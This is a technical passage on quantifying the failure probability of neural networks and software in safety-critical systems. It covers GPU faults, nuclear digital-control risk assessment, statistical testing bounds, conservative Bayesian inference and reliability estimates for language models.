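Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, reply most directly to the claim of infeasibility. Safety standards set a target for a whole safety function, such as stopping at a stop sign. Some systematic faults always remain after development, and they add to the function's actual failure rate whether or not anybody counts them. They argue that engineers should therefore estimate the probability that a remaining fault becomes active and include it when comparing the system with its target. Kläs and colleagues think this is especially reasonable for learned components, where leftover faults are likely and good methods exist for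 estimating how often they cause failures.

Their example is a network that recognises stop signs on German roads. The network may overlook a sign without giving a warning on at most 0.2% of occasions, and the engineers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this target. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, it may miss no more than 148. (How far tests can go when the target is much smaller is a separate problem.)

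Untested conditions and wrong labels then reduce the allowance. Suppose that 0.05% of demands fall outside the conditions the network was tested for, because the car has crossed into France or the sign has a new design. Nobody can test all such cases, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network fails on every one. If 0.1% of the test images also have wrong labels, they assume that each wrong label hides a miss. The network's miss rate in testing must now be below 0.05%, a quarter of the original target. A monitor that detects doubtful outputs while the car is driving raises this limit. If it catches 85 of 200 misses, the engineers credit it with catching only 30% because the sample is small, and the permitted rate rises to about 0.11%.

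This reply justifies giving the network a number but not using the hardware formula, because the number is a probability per demand, estimated from a sample of the operational profile, with no λ or test interval. Part of the number also comes from judgement, since Kläs and colleagues accept that statistics alone usually cannot supply the share of demands outside the tested conditions. Alongside the numerical argument, they keep a second one in which developers show that they have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable, which answers some of Khlaaf's worry about design problems. Nuclear engineers have a similar dispute over ordinary software.

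### A process-safety study that used equipment data

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, treats "AI failure" as a hardware item in a risk model of a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if the pressure rose too high. The model links the possible failures in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events joined by conditional probabilities, with AI failures on one side and human errors on the other. Wen draws the AI failures partly from OREDA, a reliability database for offshore equipment, and partly from expert knowledge. The resulting accident probability is between 7.6 and 110 in a million.

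Neither figure applies to neural networks. By "AI" Wen mainly means conventional control systems, alarms and emergency shutdown systems, and he excludes controllers based on machine learning because industry is still testing them. Wen gives sensor and actuator failures a probability of 10.5% to 21.5% each, but these are physical failures that an equipment database can cover. The entry closest to a network's mistakes is "model uncertainty", at 2.7% to 5.6%. Wen did not measure this range on any model, and it seems to be a generic estimate, since insufficient storage, faulty connections and communication failures have exactly the same range.

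Wen also compares the result with an earlier fault tree for the same vessel, which gives a failure probability of 8.15 in 10,000 over a year. The table of inputs gives a pressure transmitter 500 failures per million hours and a yearly failure probability of 0.0125. But 0.0125 is e^(−λt), the probability that the transmitter survives the year, so its probability of failing is 0.9875. This error makes the least reliable parts look the most reliable. A valve that fails three times as often as the transmitter gets a yearly failure probability of about 2 in a million. Combining the listed values reproduces the 8.15 in 10,000, so that figure is wrong too. Wen's conclusion that human intervention compensates for AI failure relies partly on this comparison.

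### Faults in the chips

The hardware paradigm does suit the machine that runs the network. Most large networks run on graphics chips (GPUs), and operators can count how often these fail.

Some of the failures are obvious. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time. A demand arriving at a random moment would find a server down about once in 200 times, slightly worse than the valve with the yearly test. A network that runs on one such server without a backup cannot be more reliable than that, however accurate it is.

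Pooled rates need care even for chips. Cui and colleagues found memory errors over 30 times rarer than other GPU hardware errors. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which covers a job on about 32,000 GPUs, memory was the largest cause of interruptions at 22.9%, compared with 7.4% for faulty computing units. The results differ partly because Cui and colleagues counted only memory errors too large for the chip to correct automatically. Rates also vary by chip generation, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors come 3.2 times sooner on Nvidia's H100 than on the older A100.

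The rate of memory errors depends heavily on which errors are counted. *RangeGuard* (2026) compares 35 errors per device per month in the stacked memory of AI chips with 0.07 in ordinary server memory, but notes that the two fleets did different work. Error correction fixes most of these errors. For those it cannot fix, the paper cites a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,384 H100s that was interrupted 72 times. This rate, about 3.4 interruptions per million GPU-hours, is the kind that belongs in a fault tree.

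Silent data corruption is more troublesome because the chip returns a wrong result without raising an alarm. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored training jobs at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure. The rate of faulty GPUs was about 0.4 per million GPU-hours, close to the rate in the valve example.

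But the other assumptions used for a valve hold only loosely. The incident rate was not constant, with 13 of the 18 incidents falling in the first half of the period, before operators had removed most of the bad chips. Proof tests also often missed the fault. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught only two of eight machines known to be faulty, although these were harder cases because they had already passed an earlier screening. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but its fault came back a month later.

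Poor tests raise the probability of failure considerably. The formula λτ/2 holds only if each test finds every fault, and a fault that the tests miss stays for the rest of the chip's life. For a chip that develops one fault per million hours, is tested yearly and serves for five years, the average probability of being faulty is 0.0096 if the tests find 70% of faults, the recall that Lei and colleagues cite from earlier work. If the tests find 25%, it is 0.0175, four times the value for a perfect test.

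*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Burn-in revealed a quarter of the cases. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, another 10% within six months and the remaining 40% after around a year. With so few chips the pattern is rough, but it looks more like early defects followed by ageing than a constant failure rate.

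A faulty chip does not necessarily fail on every demand. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the workload that had exposed each fault, the share of wrong results ranged from 100% down to one in 100 million. Some faults appeared only for certain input values, so a physical defect can produce a blind spot much like a learned one. At the fault rate Lei and colleagues found, a chip given a perfect test once a year would be faulty during about 1.6 of every 1,000 demands, and most faulty chips would still give the right answer on most of those. A network that misses one pedestrian in 500 would therefore probably make more errors than its chip. This is only a rough guide for a chip in a car, because the field figures come from training clusters. In the fault tree, network errors and chip errors are separate basic events under an OR gate.

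Chip faults during training need different treatment. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits at chosen points while training two small language models, causing far more errors than any cluster would suffer by chance. Most errors made in computing the model's outputs caused a sharp jump in the training loss that later steps gradually erased. Errors in the queries and keys, which a language model uses to work out which words are relevant to one another, caused a smaller jump but the largest difference at the end of training. If such damage survives until release, the random hardware failure has become a systematic fault, because every copy of the network has the damage and replacing the defective chip does not remove it.

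## Treating the network as software

A programmer's mistake, like damage to a network in training, is present in every copy. Nuclear engineers have argued since the 1990s about how to include such mistakes in a risk model. Older reactors use relays and analog electronics to measure temperature and pressure and trigger the safety systems. Power stations have been replacing this equipment with computerized systems, which the industry calls digital instrumentation and control. A PRA for one of these stations needs the probability that the software fails to shut down the reactor when it should, and some engineers doubt that such a probability exists.

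### Whether a program can have a failure probability

The doubters point out that a program does the same thing every time it starts from the same internal state and receives the same input, whereas a valve that opened yesterday may jam today. Programmers also repair a mistake once they know about it. On this view, "failure probability" is meaningless for software, because a program either contains a mistake, which somebody should fix, or it doesn't.

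Their opponents reply that the conditions that trigger a failure arrive at random. Suppose a shutdown program always ignores a pressure alarm if an operator has switched a sensor to test mode within the previous second, and never fails otherwise. If the program is in that state for one demand in 5,000, it fails on one demand in 5,000. The x in the difficulty function θ(x) now includes the program's memory as well as its input.

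Developers would fix this mistake if they found it, so in practice the analyst has to estimate the effect of unknown mistakes. If there is a 5% chance that this one exists, the probability of failure on the next demand is 0.05 × 1/5,000, or one in 100,000. The program's real failure probability is either one in 5,000 or zero, depending on whether it contains the mistake. The number in the PRA therefore reflects both chance in which conditions arise and the analyst's ignorance about which mistakes remain.

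The US National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) reported that software engineers disagreed about whether anyone could accurately assess the failure probability of software. The committee nevertheless accepted the use of such probabilities in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to compare the influence of digital failures with that of other failures. It preferred including software failures to ignoring them, since leaving them out of a fault tree is equivalent to giving them a probability of zero.

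In 2008 the NRC had Brookhaven National Laboratory convene specialists in software reliability and risk assessment to find a "philosophical basis" for including software failures in a PRA. They concluded that software failure is deterministic, but that a probabilistic description is legitimate because nobody knows all the variables that govern it. People assign probabilities to a coin toss, which is also deterministic, for the same reason.

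Garrett and Apostolakis had agreed with the doubters, in *Context in the Risk Assessment of Digital Systems* (1999), that software does not behave randomly. They argued that it fails when it meets a context its designers did not prepare it for, and that the uncertainty lies in the inputs and the surroundings. They called such a context "error-forcing", a term from human reliability analysis. They proposed that the analyst look for these contexts and estimate how often each one arises, instead of attaching a probability to the software.

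To find the contexts, they used the dynamic flowgraph methodology. The analyst describes the plant and the program in decision tables, then works backwards from an accident to the combinations of conditions that would cause it. The NRC's *Current State of Reliability Modeling Methodologies for Digital Systems*, a review written at Ohio State University in 2006, ranked this method in its top two, but it used subjective criteria and concluded that no single method met every requirement.

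Searching for contexts has a practical advantage over estimating a failure probability alone, because engineers learn what to fix. But the calculated risk leaves out any context nobody finds, and most of a finished system's remaining mistakes are ones nobody found. An analyst who wants to account for those mistakes still needs a probability from another source.

### What each method counts as evidence

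The Electric Power Research Institute stated in *Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2012) that engineers had no generally accepted method for estimating the failure probability of software. The available methods differ mainly in the kind of evidence they use.

**Failures found in testing.** A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failures that testers find over time, assuming that developers repair each fault. In a common version, the expected number of failures found by time t is a(1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the total number of faults and b is the rate at which testing reveals each fault. With 20 faults and b = 0.01 per hour, testers would have found about 19 after 300 hours. The remaining fault would cause about one failure per 100 hours.

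Fitting the curve requires many failures, and good safety software produces few. According to the Ohio State review, one growth model had been useful for the Space Shuttle, but nuclear plants lacked the failure data it requires.

A Bayesian belief network uses judgements about the quality of the development process to estimate the likely number of faults, and from that number a failure probability. Experts supply most of the conditional probabilities. The NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems*, a draft that Brookhaven prepared in 2011, developed this approach further, along with a growth model for failures on demand and a form of statistical testing.

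The experts' opinions can dominate the result. Suppose they think a program is equally likely to have a failure probability of one in 100,000 or one in 1,000. The average is about 5 in 10,000. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises to 73%, but the average only falls to 2.8 in 10,000. A team that started with more confidence in the developers would get a much lower average from the same tests.

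**Complexity and verification.** Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability*, turned this kind of judgement into a simple grid. They gave the verification process a level v from 0 to 4, corresponding to the safety integrity level, with 0 for a process that meets no level. They gave complexity a value c of 1 for high, 2 for medium and 3 for low. The failure probability on their grid is then:

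P = 10^−(v + c)

Complex software without adequate verification fails on one demand in 10, and simple software with the highest level of verification fails on one in 10 million. Bäckström and colleagues acknowledge that the hundredfold difference between high and low complexity is an assumption.

They also had operating data for a widely used control platform that had run in more than 60 nuclear-related plants. The data included two failures in 3.4 million hours for one type of fault, in the messages that processors exchange. They had no comparable data for the failure that matters most in a PRA, in which the software does not act when the plant needs it. Such a fault shows up only on a real demand, and no suitable demand had occurred.

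**The type of defect.** In *Application of Orthogonal Defect Classification for Software Reliability Analysis*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2022) developed ORCAS, a method that sorts defects by how programmers fixed them. For example, a missing input check and a wrong procedure belong to different classes. From 402 defect reports on open-source databases, an operating system and a driving-assistance program, they estimated how often each class leads to a missing, late or wrong output.

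They tried the method on a pressure sensor's software. In 10,687 tests, eight defects had been found, of which six were missing checks and two were wrong procedures. They divided the number of defects in each class by the number of tests, then multiplied the result by the share of those defects that leads to each kind of bad output. Counting each test as an hour, they calculated a total failure rate of 0.000585 per hour, or one failure in about 1,700 hours.

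Chen and colleagues present this as an upper limit, because developers would repair the eight defects before using the sensor. It is still hard to interpret as a failure rate in service, because the tests deliberately covered unusual combinations of inputs instead of sampling the operational profile, and the result depends directly on the assumption of one hour per test. When testing finds no defects, Chen and colleagues use another method, BAHAMAS, which borrows techniques from human reliability analysis.

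Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, used BAHAMAS to obtain a failure probability of 0.000187 for the software in each processor of a reactor shutdown system. They then scored eight qualities, such as similarity of inputs, testing and safety culture, to estimate what share of these failures would affect several processors together. For the eight processors that decide whether a shutdown is necessary, they estimated that 42.9% of software failures affect all eight, compared with 4.5% of hardware failures. Another 56.8% of software failures affect the two processors in one division of the system, which read the same sensors, and the remaining 0.3% affect a single processor. They chose the weights in the scoring table to reflect their expectation that identical software mostly fails together, so these percentages do not measure how often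 it does.

In statistical testing, engineers sample test cases from the operational profile and calculate the failure probability from the results. The Brookhaven version draws its cases from the accident contexts in the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, because those are the conditions in which the plant would depend on the software. The method doesn't require judging the developers, but the number of tests limits how small a failure probability it can support.

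### Six models of one protection system

Six organisations built separate risk models of the same fictional plant between 2017 and 2021 to test how much the modelling itself affects the results (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023, *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C*). The plant's shutdown system had four identical divisions, each with two subsystems. The group had no measured failure probabilities, so it agreed on values of one in 100,000 per demand for an operating system and one in 10,000 for application software.

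| Organisation | Basic events in the model | Shutdown signal fails, per 10,000 demands | The same with fully independent subsystems, per 10 million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 64 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| VTT (Finland) | 72 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| GRS (Germany) | 460 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| KAERI (South Korea) | 2,664 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| NRG (Netherlands) | 5,546 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| UJV (Czech Republic) | 5,857 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

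The amount of detail in a model hardly affected its result. EDF's model, with 64 basic events, gave nearly the same result as KAERI's, with 2,664. The two highest results were high mainly because of a shortcut in the modelling software, which treated any shared failure of four or more of the 16 input modules as a failure of all of them.

Shared failures mattered far more. If the two subsystems had nothing in common, the shutdown signal would fail roughly 700 to 4,000 times less often, depending on the model.

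Despite their agreement, the models also differ widely in how much software contributes to failure. In VTT's model, software accounts for about two thirds of the probability that the whole protection system fails. In the model from Germany's GRS, it accounts for about 3%, because GRS assumed that identical software fails together much less often. UJV treated the agreed probabilities as totals to divide among the software modules, while the others applied them to each module.

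Porthin and colleagues concluded that there was still no consensus on how to estimate software failure probabilities or the share of failures that copies have in common. Analysts typically use standard values or expert judgement. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that different analysts can build equivalent fault trees, but it is no evidence that one in 10,000 is the right failure probability for the software. A follow-up project with more realistic conditions began in 2022.

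### Designing for software that fails

The NRC's 1993 licensing policy avoided the need to estimate the probability of software failure. It requires an applicant to analyse each accident in the plant's safety case as if a software fault had disabled all the redundant channels at once. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needs a diverse means of protection, meaning one unlikely to fail for the same reason.

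The National Research Council warned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission against relying on "nameplate" diversity, such as a different programming language, a separate team or another vendor's equipment. Two teams working from the same wrong requirement can make the same mistake. The council also found that regulators in other industries generally had no equivalent diversity policy, because they approach safety differently.

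In 2022 NRC staff proposed expanding the policy, and the commissioners approved a modified version in 2023. Applicants may now use risk information to argue that a particular shared failure does not need a diverse backup. The software's failure probability therefore matters more in licensing, although engineers still disagree about how to estimate it.

A risk argument can succeed without a precise number. Suppose both of the boiler's safety channels run the same program, and the boiler also has a mechanical relief valve that fails on one demand in 100, independently of the program. With one demand in ten years, the boiler would explode once in 1,000 years even if the program always failed. If the owner's target is once in 100,000 years, the program can fail on up to one demand in 100 and still meet it. The decision is therefore the same whether the program's true failure rate is one in 1,000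 or one in 10,000.

EPRI recommends that the analyst first run the PRA with a rough model of the digital system, then check how sensitive the plant's risk is to it, and add detail only where it matters. The conclusion changes without the valve, because the program would then have to meet the whole target alone and could fail no more than once in 10,000 demands.

### What the operating records contain

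Operating experience could in principle settle such questions. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, searched 1,580 event reports that US plants filed from 2016 to 2023 and confirmed 43 involving digital systems, 23 concerning hardware and 20 software. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about 5.6% of all such shutdowns in the period.

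A broader industry database yielded 636 possible digital failures between 1997 and 2023, of which 178 involved software. The cause was unknown for 61% of the software events and 88.5% of the hardware events.

Analysts cannot calculate failure probabilities from these counts, because the databases do not consistently record how many devices were in use, how many hours they ran, or how many demands they received. Twenty software events would be far more worrying in 1,000 demands than in 100 million. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data can help identify how digital systems fail, but are not yet good enough for routine reliability estimates.

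They also distinguish two kinds of shared failure that a fault tree should treat differently. Redundant processors may all fail to perform the same function, which a beta factor can represent. One digital failure may also disable several different functions, and the analyst should then draw that dependence explicitly in the tree. For example, if one network supplies both an automatic brake and the driver's warning, the analyst should place its failure under both branches as the same event.

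### Which methods suit a network

The reply to the doubters, that the inputs arrive at random, also applies to a network with fixed weights. The consultancy Adelard takes much the same view in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which it wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Adelard considers failures of AI components systematic in principle but finds it more practical to treat them as random, because systematically analysing the inputs that cause them is essentially impossible.

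Estimating the number is harder because most software methods rely on design evidence that a network does not have. In ordinary development, engineers break the system's requirements into detailed ones, implement each in a particular part of the code, and check that part against its requirement. A reviewer can then trace a requirement such as "shut down above this pressure" to the lines that implement it.

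According to Adelard, nobody can trace a network's weights to individual requirements. Developers state a general aim, such as finding people in an image, and training sets the weights from their examples. Adelard adds that if anyone could state the correct output for every input in advance, they could probably write an ordinary program instead.

This weakens both parts of the safety argument that UK nuclear regulation expects for computer-based systems. The first is evidence of excellent production, meaning that developers followed practices known to prevent and remove faults. For networks, good practice is still changing quickly and prevents faults less dependably than it does for conventional software. The second is independent assessment, which for a trained network mostly means testing it from the outside.

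The individual methods run into different difficulties:

- Growth models assume that a repair removes one fault and leaves the rest of the program much as it was. Retraining to correct one error changes the network's behaviour on every input and, as Adelard points out, is likely to introduce new errors. Each point on the curve would describe a different network.
- The grid of complexity and verification would give absurd results if an analyst applied it only to the code. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, so a careful developer could claim low complexity and the highest verification level, which gives one failure in 10 million demands. The same code would run a network that misses one pedestrian in 500.
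- ORCAS sorts defects by how programmers fix them, but developers fix most network errors the same way, by changing the data and retraining. Nearly every defect would end up in one class, and the 402 reports behind the method describe ordinary code.
- A search for error-forcing contexts can still find conditions such as fog, but the analyst has to find them by experiment, because there are no decision tables to work through backwards.
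- Statistical testing transfers best, since it never depended on the design. Testing a network costs more, however, because a person usually has to decide what the right answer is for each case.

The older methods remain useful for the ordinary code around the network. That code resizes camera images, passes them on in the right format, and turns the network's output into a command. A missing input check is as likely there as in a pressure sensor's code. The analyst can model a failure of this code as its own basic event, estimate its probability with software methods, and combine it with the network's errors under an OR gate.

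The 1993 policy also applies to networks, because it requires only an assessment of whether the plant would survive if the software failed. Adelard recommends the same approach for AI. Since nobody can show that these components are as reliable as conventional ones, the safety argument should concentrate on whether the rest of the system can detect or tolerate their failures. One option is to restrict the network's output to a safe range. For the boiler, a network could adjust the burner within limits while a separate mechanical switch cuts off the burner at high pressure.

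### Evidence from the training process

Developers could try to replace the missing design evidence with evidence about training. Under the three principles Adelard proposes, the data should be relevant to the intended use, trustworthy (with correct labels and no missing features), and sufficient to cover the conditions the system will meet, including accidents and failed sensors. Adelard also expects developers to document why they selected the data and to keep the data, training procedure and model under version control.

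Process evidence is less precise than a design record. In van der Wal and colleagues' experiment with random seeds, the two outliers would have had the same documentation of data and procedure as the other networks of their size, so an operator cannot determine from process evidence alone whether the installed network is an outlier.

The same experiment offers some support for process evidence, because most networks of the same size had nearly the same average accuracy. A well-documented process may predict roughly how often its networks fail, even if it cannot predict where. To turn this into a probability, researchers would have to rate many training processes, follow the resulting networks in use and compare their failure rates. Nuclear engineers have not done this for ordinary software and still rely on judgement to link verification level to failure probability, so there is little reason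 to expect a reliable scale for networks soon.

Training records are more useful for checking a number that came from tests. Developers often split one collection of examples into a training set and a test set. Adelard warns that the test set then has the same gaps as the training set, so a good score cannot reveal them. If every pedestrian image was taken in summer, the network could miss one pedestrian in 1,000 in testing and far more in winter. A record of when and where the images were taken would reveal this gap.

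The records can also help estimate the share of demands outside the tested conditions, which Kläs and colleagues needed and could not get from statistics alone. If the records show that the data contain no snow, and weather statistics show that 0.5% of journeys take place in it, the analyst has a basis for that figure. Kläs and colleagues assume that the network fails on every demand in untested conditions, so snow would add about one failure in 200 demands. That is more than twice the 0.2% that their stop-sign example allows, so the developers would have to collect images of snow, or the operator would have to keep the system off when it snows.

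## How small a failure probability testing can support

Statistical testing is the software method that best suits a neural network, but somebody has to run every demand and judge the result. About 300 demands without a failure support a claim that the failure probability is below one in 100, but nobody can run enough to support a claim of one in a billion.

### From a test log to a bound

The analyst draws n demands at random from the operational profile, so that conditions such as fog appear as often in the test as in use. Someone judges each output against the written definition of failure. The analyst then counts the failures and calculates an upper bound on the failure probability, p.

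Judging whether a decision was correct can be the hardest step. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor in an automated car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, the recording shows whether it ended safely. If the monitor brakes the car, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. In the paper's invented example, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed ones. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish between them, and an assessor using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

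The bound is easiest to derive for a test without failures. If each demand fails independently with probability p, all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

A claim of at most one in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 clean demands. Each failure during the test makes the required test longer:

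| Failures in the test | Demands needed for 1 in 100 | For 1 in 10,000 | For 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 1,050 | 105,000 | 10.5 million |

The 95% describes the procedure: a component worse than the bound would pass such a test at most one time in 20. A Bayesian analysis instead gives a probability for p itself, starting from a prior distribution that expresses what the assessor believed before the test. If the prior is uniform, meaning that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then after n clean demands:

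P(p ≤ b) = 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1)

This gives practically the same bound, 3/n. The average of p is 1/(n + 2), or about one in 30,000 after 30,000 demands without a failure. The same formula gives the 1/1002 that Werling and colleagues estimated for a sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters. A fault tree that works with averages should use the average, and one that works with upper limits should use the bound.

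Running 30,000 simulated demands takes 50 minutes at a tenth of a second each, but a person who needs a minute to judge each output would take 500 hours to judge them all.

### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Regulators of civil aircraft ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what a period of failure-free running says about such a requirement. If the assessor begins with no preference among failure rates and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the probability of surviving another t hours is:

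R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

A stronger prior belief shortens the test, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who wants to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after only 1,000 hours of testing. One prior that produces this result gives the software a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing. A good record of earlier products adds little support. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is 11/12.

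Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli's calculation has an exception for safety functions that rarely act. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. They doubted that this would help much, because slow systems usually take longer over each input and somebody still has to check the answer. Computers have become much faster since then, but a faster computer doesn't reduce the number of inputs to test or the time a person needs to judge each answer.

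Redundancy does not get around this limit either. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three programs that vote once a second, each of which fails once in a million executions. If the programs fail independently, the system fails in about one in 100 million hour-long missions. If they don't, the probability of failure could be anything from zero to one in 100. To rule out the higher probability, testers would have to show that two programs almost never fail together, which takes as much testing as it would to support the original claim.

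Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the surrounding system so that nobody needs such a claim. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which an assessor could never assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Supporting a claim at that limit requires the 30,000 failure-free demands in the table.

### What a partial prior belief buys

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution, though they may be able to defend one or two facts about it. Conservative Bayesian inference gives the worst result over all priors that agree with those facts.

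In the version by Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, the assessor states only a probability P₀ that the software has no dangerous fault at all. They proved that the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single failure probability, q. After t clean demands, the chance that the next f demands also succeed is:

[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^(t+f)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^t]

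The assessor uses whichever q makes this smallest. A q close to 1 gives an optimistic answer, even though it assumes very unreliable software. Such software would almost certainly have failed the first test, so a single success would almost prove the software faultless. The worst value is around 1/t, where the software fails rarely enough to have survived the test but often enough to fail later.

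If P₀ is 0.5, the formula gives at least an 83% chance of surviving as many demands again, compared with 50% under a uniform prior. With a uniform prior, it takes about 10,000 failure-free demands to support a failure probability of one in 10,000 on the next demand. It takes about 2,800 if P₀ is 0.5 and about 400 if P₀ is 0.9.

Hardly anyone could defend a P₀ above zero for a network that reads camera images, and a single failure disproves it. The assessor then has to give probabilities for ranges of p. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves this case in general form. Under a uniform prior, claiming a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands takes 4,602 failure-free demands. An assessor who keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of p, divided at one in a million and one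 in 10,000, needs 46,861. Most of the apparent evidence in the first calculation came from the smooth shape of the uniform prior, which nobody had justified.

One failure raises the two requirements to 9,229 and 52,320 demands. If the upper boundary lies above about one in 4,600, no amount of failure-free operation after one failure can support the claim. The method therefore reduces testing only for an assessor with good grounds for a strong prior belief. Everyone else has to test for longer, but can see how much a conventional result depended on the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 paper that applies conservative inference to automated vehicles, argues that common uses of Bayesian methods invite this kind of accidental misuse.

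### Reliability ranges for language models

HIP-LLM, the method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar idea to language models. The paper defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated operational profile.

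The method has three levels: the whole model, domains such as coding, and subdomains such as data-science programming. Each subdomain has its own success probability θ. Within a domain, these come from one shared distribution with an average μ and a strength ν, which expresses how closely the subdomains resemble each other. Results in one subdomain therefore shift the estimates for its neighbours, especially those with little data. The method treats separate domains as independent. Weights from the operational profile combine everything into one success probability:

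p = Σ Wᵢ Σ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ

Here Wᵢ is the share of tasks in domain i, and Ωᵢⱼ is the share of that domain's tasks in subdomain j. The chance of completing n tasks in a row without failure is pⁿ.

The assessor enters prior beliefs as ranges. For example, the average success rate in reasoning might lie between 0.8 and 0.9, with the weight of 30 to 100 earlier observations. The method calculates a result for many combinations of values within these ranges and reports a band that contains all the results.

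Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried it on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used two public programming benchmarks (MBPP and DS-1000) and two public reading comprehension benchmarks (BoolQ and RACE-H), and ran each task in a new session. They used the benchmark sizes as a proxy for the operational profile, so coding received 15% of the weight.

In a simulation with 1,900 results and a true success probability of 0.586, HIP-LLM gave a median between 0.571 and 0.575 and a 90% interval from 0.553 to 0.594, using benchmark sizes as weights. An ordinary analysis with uniform priors gave an interval from 0.555 to 0.592. With this much data, uncertainty about the prior hardly widens the interval.

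Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the simulations with ten times as much data, two of the bands for the median lie entirely outside the 90% interval for the same case. The text gives all four models an 80% to 87% chance of completing the next task, but the paper's accuracy table, with the same weights, implies about 68% for GPT-4o. The method is sounder than these estimates. Even a model that succeeds 87% of the time would complete ten tasks in a row only a quarter of the time, so none of these results come near the one-in-10,000 failure probability expected of a safety function.

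### An operational profile nobody knows

HIP-LLM takes the profile as given, and its reliability estimate can depend heavily on that profile. GPT-4o answered 91% of the BoolQ questions correctly and 55% of the RACE-H questions. Raising the share of RACE-H questions from 10% to 90% lowers GPT-4o's expected success in reading comprehension from 87% to 59%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change lowers it by about five percentage points.

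A failure-free test supports a weaker bound if its mix of conditions differs from real use. Suppose a system handles 30,000 encounters with pedestrians without failure, and 1% of them, or 300, are in fog. The test is consistent with a failure probability in fog as high as 3/300, or one in 100. If 10% of real encounters happen in fog, the overall bound is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, instead of one in 10,000. Bishop and Povyakalo address this problem in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.

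The total number of test cases does not show whether the test covered conditions in the same proportions as operation. To check, the analyst has to sort the cases by condition and compare each condition's share with its share in operating records. For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest sorting logged tasks into categories, counting them, and updating the category weights as new logs arrive. The comparison will still miss any condition that nobody recorded.

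### Graders that make mistakes

If a grader passes a share m of real failures and wrongly fails a share f of good outputs, the failure rate in the log is:

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the true p is one in 10,000 and f is one in 1,000. In 30,000 demands the log will contain about 33 failures, only three of them real. A person can find the error by reviewing the outputs that the grader rejected, and 33 is few enough to check.

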